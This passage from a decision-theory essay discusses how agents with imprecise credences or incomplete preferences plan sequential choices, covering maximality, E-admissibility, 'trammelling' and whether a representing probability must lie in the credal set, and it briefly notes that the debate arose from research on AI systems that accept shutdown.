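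The same difficulty arises for an agent with precise beliefs and imprecise values, so it isn't specific to imprecise beliefs. Suppose a friend flips a fair coin and offers her two museum passes for a concert ticket if it lands heads, or two concert tickets for a museum pass if it lands tails. Accepting whichever swap is offered gains her half a ticket and half a pass on average, so it is better than always declining if she values both. But when the offer arrives, she can't compare what she would give with what she would get, so she may decline whichever way the coin lands.

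Adding a rule for choosing among acceptable plans can make the problem worse. In the coin example, an agent who uses maximin first plans to bet after either answer, because that plan guarantees an expected value of 0.1, while each of the other acceptable plans could have an expected value as low as −0.15. But if she applies maximin again after hearing the answer, she will decline the bet whichever answer she heard, and so gain nothing.

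Defenders of this two-stage procedure concede that replanning from current beliefs alone makes an agent dynamically inconsistent. They say she should also discard any plan that was worse than another from a fixed earlier standpoint. In the coin example, this again means judging the whole plan, not just the part that remains. She can apply maximin once, at the start, and keep betting after either answer.

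How much she differs from a resolute maximin agent depends on the role maximin plays. If she uses it only to pick between plans that she can't compare, keeping to the bet goes against none of her preferences. If it expresses what she wants after hearing the answer, keeping to the bet does go against her preferences, and she needs a defence of resolute choice. Someone who accepts time-slice rationality will reject the earlier standpoint and say that she may decline after either answer without making a mistake.

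### Does she end up acting as if her preferences were complete?

This part of the debate arose from work on AI systems that would accept being shut down, because one proposal needs such systems to have stable gaps in their preferences. Petersen replied to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that agents with such gaps pursue strategies worse than others available to them.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell illustrate a gap with someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either one. As with the slightly improved bets, no utility function can represent her preferences.

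If Dynamic Strong Maximality prevents losses, it might do so only by making an agent with preferential gaps behave as though she had none. Petersen calls this "trammelling". Wentworth pressed the objection in the discussion below Petersen's post. As he understood the rule, the agent picks one of the permitted plans at the start, then behaves as though she had complete preferences that agree with it. On that reading, all the trammelling happens at the first moment, and someone who cares about what the agent does would take little comfort from the fact that she could have picked another plan.

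Petersen answers with Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require, and the choice she makes. If you take a banana when you could have had an apple, your choice shows that your preferences allowed the banana, but not that they ruled out the apple. Petersen's own example is a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water five metres away in another direction. Once the mule sets off, you can predict where it will end up, but it doesn't follow that it preferred that destination or had to go there.

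The rain tickets show how both can be right. A+ and B+ are tickets A and B with 0.05 added to each payoff. Suppose the agent chooses first between A and B+, then between A+ and B. She keeps both tickets she picks, and she knows about both choices from the start.

| Choices | Total if it rains | Total if it doesn't | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A+ | 2.05 | 0.05 | p is at least 0.525 |
| B+, then A+ | 1.10 | 1.10 | p is from 0.475 to 0.525 |
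| B+, then B | 0.05 | 2.05 | p is at most 0.475 |
| A, then B | 1.00 | 1.00 | never |

Maximality permits every plan except A followed by B. Whichever permitted plan she picks, some probability fits everything she does, as Wentworth would expect. But no single probability makes all three permitted plans optimal. An expected-utility maximiser with p = 0.475 would be indifferent between B+ followed by A+ and B+ followed by B, and would reject A followed by A+. Someone who assigned her that probability would therefore wrongly predict that she could never choose two A tickets. She has a plan representation, as Wentworth describes, but no ranking representation, as Petersen describes.

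If she meets the same two choices on another occasion and treats them as a new problem, she may take two A tickets the first time and two B tickets the second, although no single p fits both choices. If she knew from the start that she would face the choices twice, with the same rain deciding all the payoffs, maximality would forbid this combination. It would give her 2.10 in total, whereas taking one improved ticket of each kind both times would give her 2.20. She therefore has fewer chances to act on different probabilities when she includes more of her future choices in one plan.

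That favours Wentworth's side for an agent who foresees every choice she will make. If mixtures are available and her credal set is closed and convex, one probability function in the set fits her plan for her whole life. The function may still play only a small role, because her preferences did not make her choose that plan over another.

Petersen's formal results on trammelling concern agents who don't foresee everything. Suppose such an agent trades A for B, expecting no further choices, and then unexpectedly gets the chance to swap B for A−. Under an extended version of his rule, she compares A− with everything she knows she could have had, including A. She must therefore keep B, even though she can't compare it with A−. Petersen accepts that this is a form of trammelling, but he proves limits on it in decision trees without chance events. If she discovers new choices but no new outcomes,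 it doesn't happen. If new outcomes appear, her choice stays open between the best options in different "comparability classes". She can compare any two options in the same class, but no two from different classes.

That limit doesn't apply to most agents with credal sets, because their options don't fall into such groups. If p runs from 0.3 to 0.7, our agent prefers a sure 0.8 to both ticket A and ticket B, but she can't compare A with B. Petersen's theorem assumes that comparability is transitive, and here it is not. His more general result, that choice stays open between options that she can't compare and that nothing else beats, doesn't need this assumption.

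### Does the representing function have to be in her set?

An agent who plans ahead is sometimes not allowed to stay neutral, even when she has no idea which side to take. Suppose a friend is about to give $1,000 to a charity and asks what you think of it. He will give $2,000 if you praise it, nothing if you criticise it, and the original $1,000 if you say nothing. You can't tell whether the charity does more good than harm. Before you answer, you can do some research that will turn up either a small point in the charity's favour or a small point against it, with equal probability.

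Let v be the value of each $1,000 given, on your present evidence, and suppose that your credal set allows any v from −10 to 10. A favourable finding raises v by 1 and an unfavourable one lowers it by 1. Your main plans are then worth:

| Plan after the research | Expected value | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | v | never |
| Praise whatever you find | 2v | v is at least 1 |
| Criticise whatever you find | 0 | v is at most −1 |
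| Praise or criticise according to the finding | v + 1 | v is from −1 to 1 |

Following the research is better than saying nothing by 1 under every function. It leaves the expected donation at $1,000 but moves money from the case where you find something bad to the case where you find something good. Whatever you find, you still can't tell whether the donation is good, and you could stay silent if you considered only your choice at that point. But as with Elga's bets, it is impermissible to plan to stay silent whatever you find.

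This depends on knowing the chance of a favourable finding fairly exactly. If that chance is q, following the research beats silence by 1 + (2q − 1)v. If q could be 0.6 and v could be −10, the difference could be −1, because you would expect to increase a harmful donation, and silence becomes permissible again. If q were precisely 0.6, you could restore the argument by arranging for the donations to average $1,000, but no arrangement works for a whole range of q. The research may also have side effects you can't evaluate. Then you might be unable to compare doing it with not doing it, though once you had done it, acting on the finding would still be better than silence.

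Using a second standard to choose among the permitted plans can have odd results here too. Suppose that, by this standard, you prefer staying silent to praising the charity whatever the research finds, and prefer unconditional praise to letting your advice depend on the finding. Maximality excludes silence because letting your advice depend on the finding is better for the world. The second standard then selects unconditional praise. You have given up silence for a plan that you like less and can't show to be better for the world, because of a third plan that you don't adopt. Levi's use of security to choose among E-admissible options leads to similar reversals when the available options change.

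The more general question is what avoiding beaten plans implies about belief. If a plan has a representing function, you act as though you believed that function. One might require the function to be in your credal set, so that you could reasonably have believed it. This would be a demanding standard for people who think they can't tell whether their acts do more good or harm in the long run, and who choose on other grounds. Even if some function makes a whole life of such choices best, it might be one that nobody would find credible.

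A defender can reply that the function is a mathematical description of behaviour and need not be a reasonable belief. One possible answer uses betting. Suppose that you might at any time have to give a probability for H and be paid according to its accuracy. For example, with a forecast of x you could lose (1 − x)² if H is true and x² if it is false. Under a function that gives H probability p, the expected loss is (x − p)² + p(1 − p), so the best forecast is p. Your plan therefore includes forecasts that reveal the function that represents you. If you may forecast only probabilities in your set, that function must also be in your set.

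But maximality doesn't restrict forecasts in this way unless the set is convex. Suppose your set for H contains the probabilities from 0.2 to 0.49 and from 0.51 to 0.7. Maximality permits you to forecast 0.5, because any lower forecast has a worse expected score if the probability of H is 0.51, and any higher one has a worse expected score if it is 0.49. Randomising between forecasts only worsens the expected score. So you may act on a probability of 0.5, although no function in your set gives H that probability.

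Maximality has this feature because a plan that is better than another under two functions is also better under every average of them. Adding these averages to the set therefore never changes what maximality permits. If the set is closed and all mixtures of plans are available, Walley's result guarantees that any plan maximality permits has a representing function in the set's convex hull, which contains all those averages, but not necessarily in the set itself.

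The defender's reply seems right. Avoiding beaten plans doesn't show that the representing function is a reasonable belief, and a credal set that contains just the reasonable beliefs need not be convex. The experts who disagreed about allergies and sunshine both thought the two were independent, but they are not independent under an average of the experts' opinions. The reply also reveals a drawback of maximality, which is that an agent can act on opinions she would reject if someone proposed them to her.

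Suppose that, in the charity example, the only values of v you find reasonable are −10 and 10, so you think the donation matters a great deal but don't know in which direction. Maximality still permits you to follow the research, which is best only if v is between −1 and 1. If you did, you would be acting as though the donation hardly mattered. Applying E-admissibility to whole plans prevents this, because it requires the plan to be best under a function in the set, whatever the set's shape. But whatever the research finds, praising the charity is best at v = 10 and criticising it is best at v = −10. Under E-admissibility, you would therefore have to choose between praise and criticism without regard to the only evidence you have.
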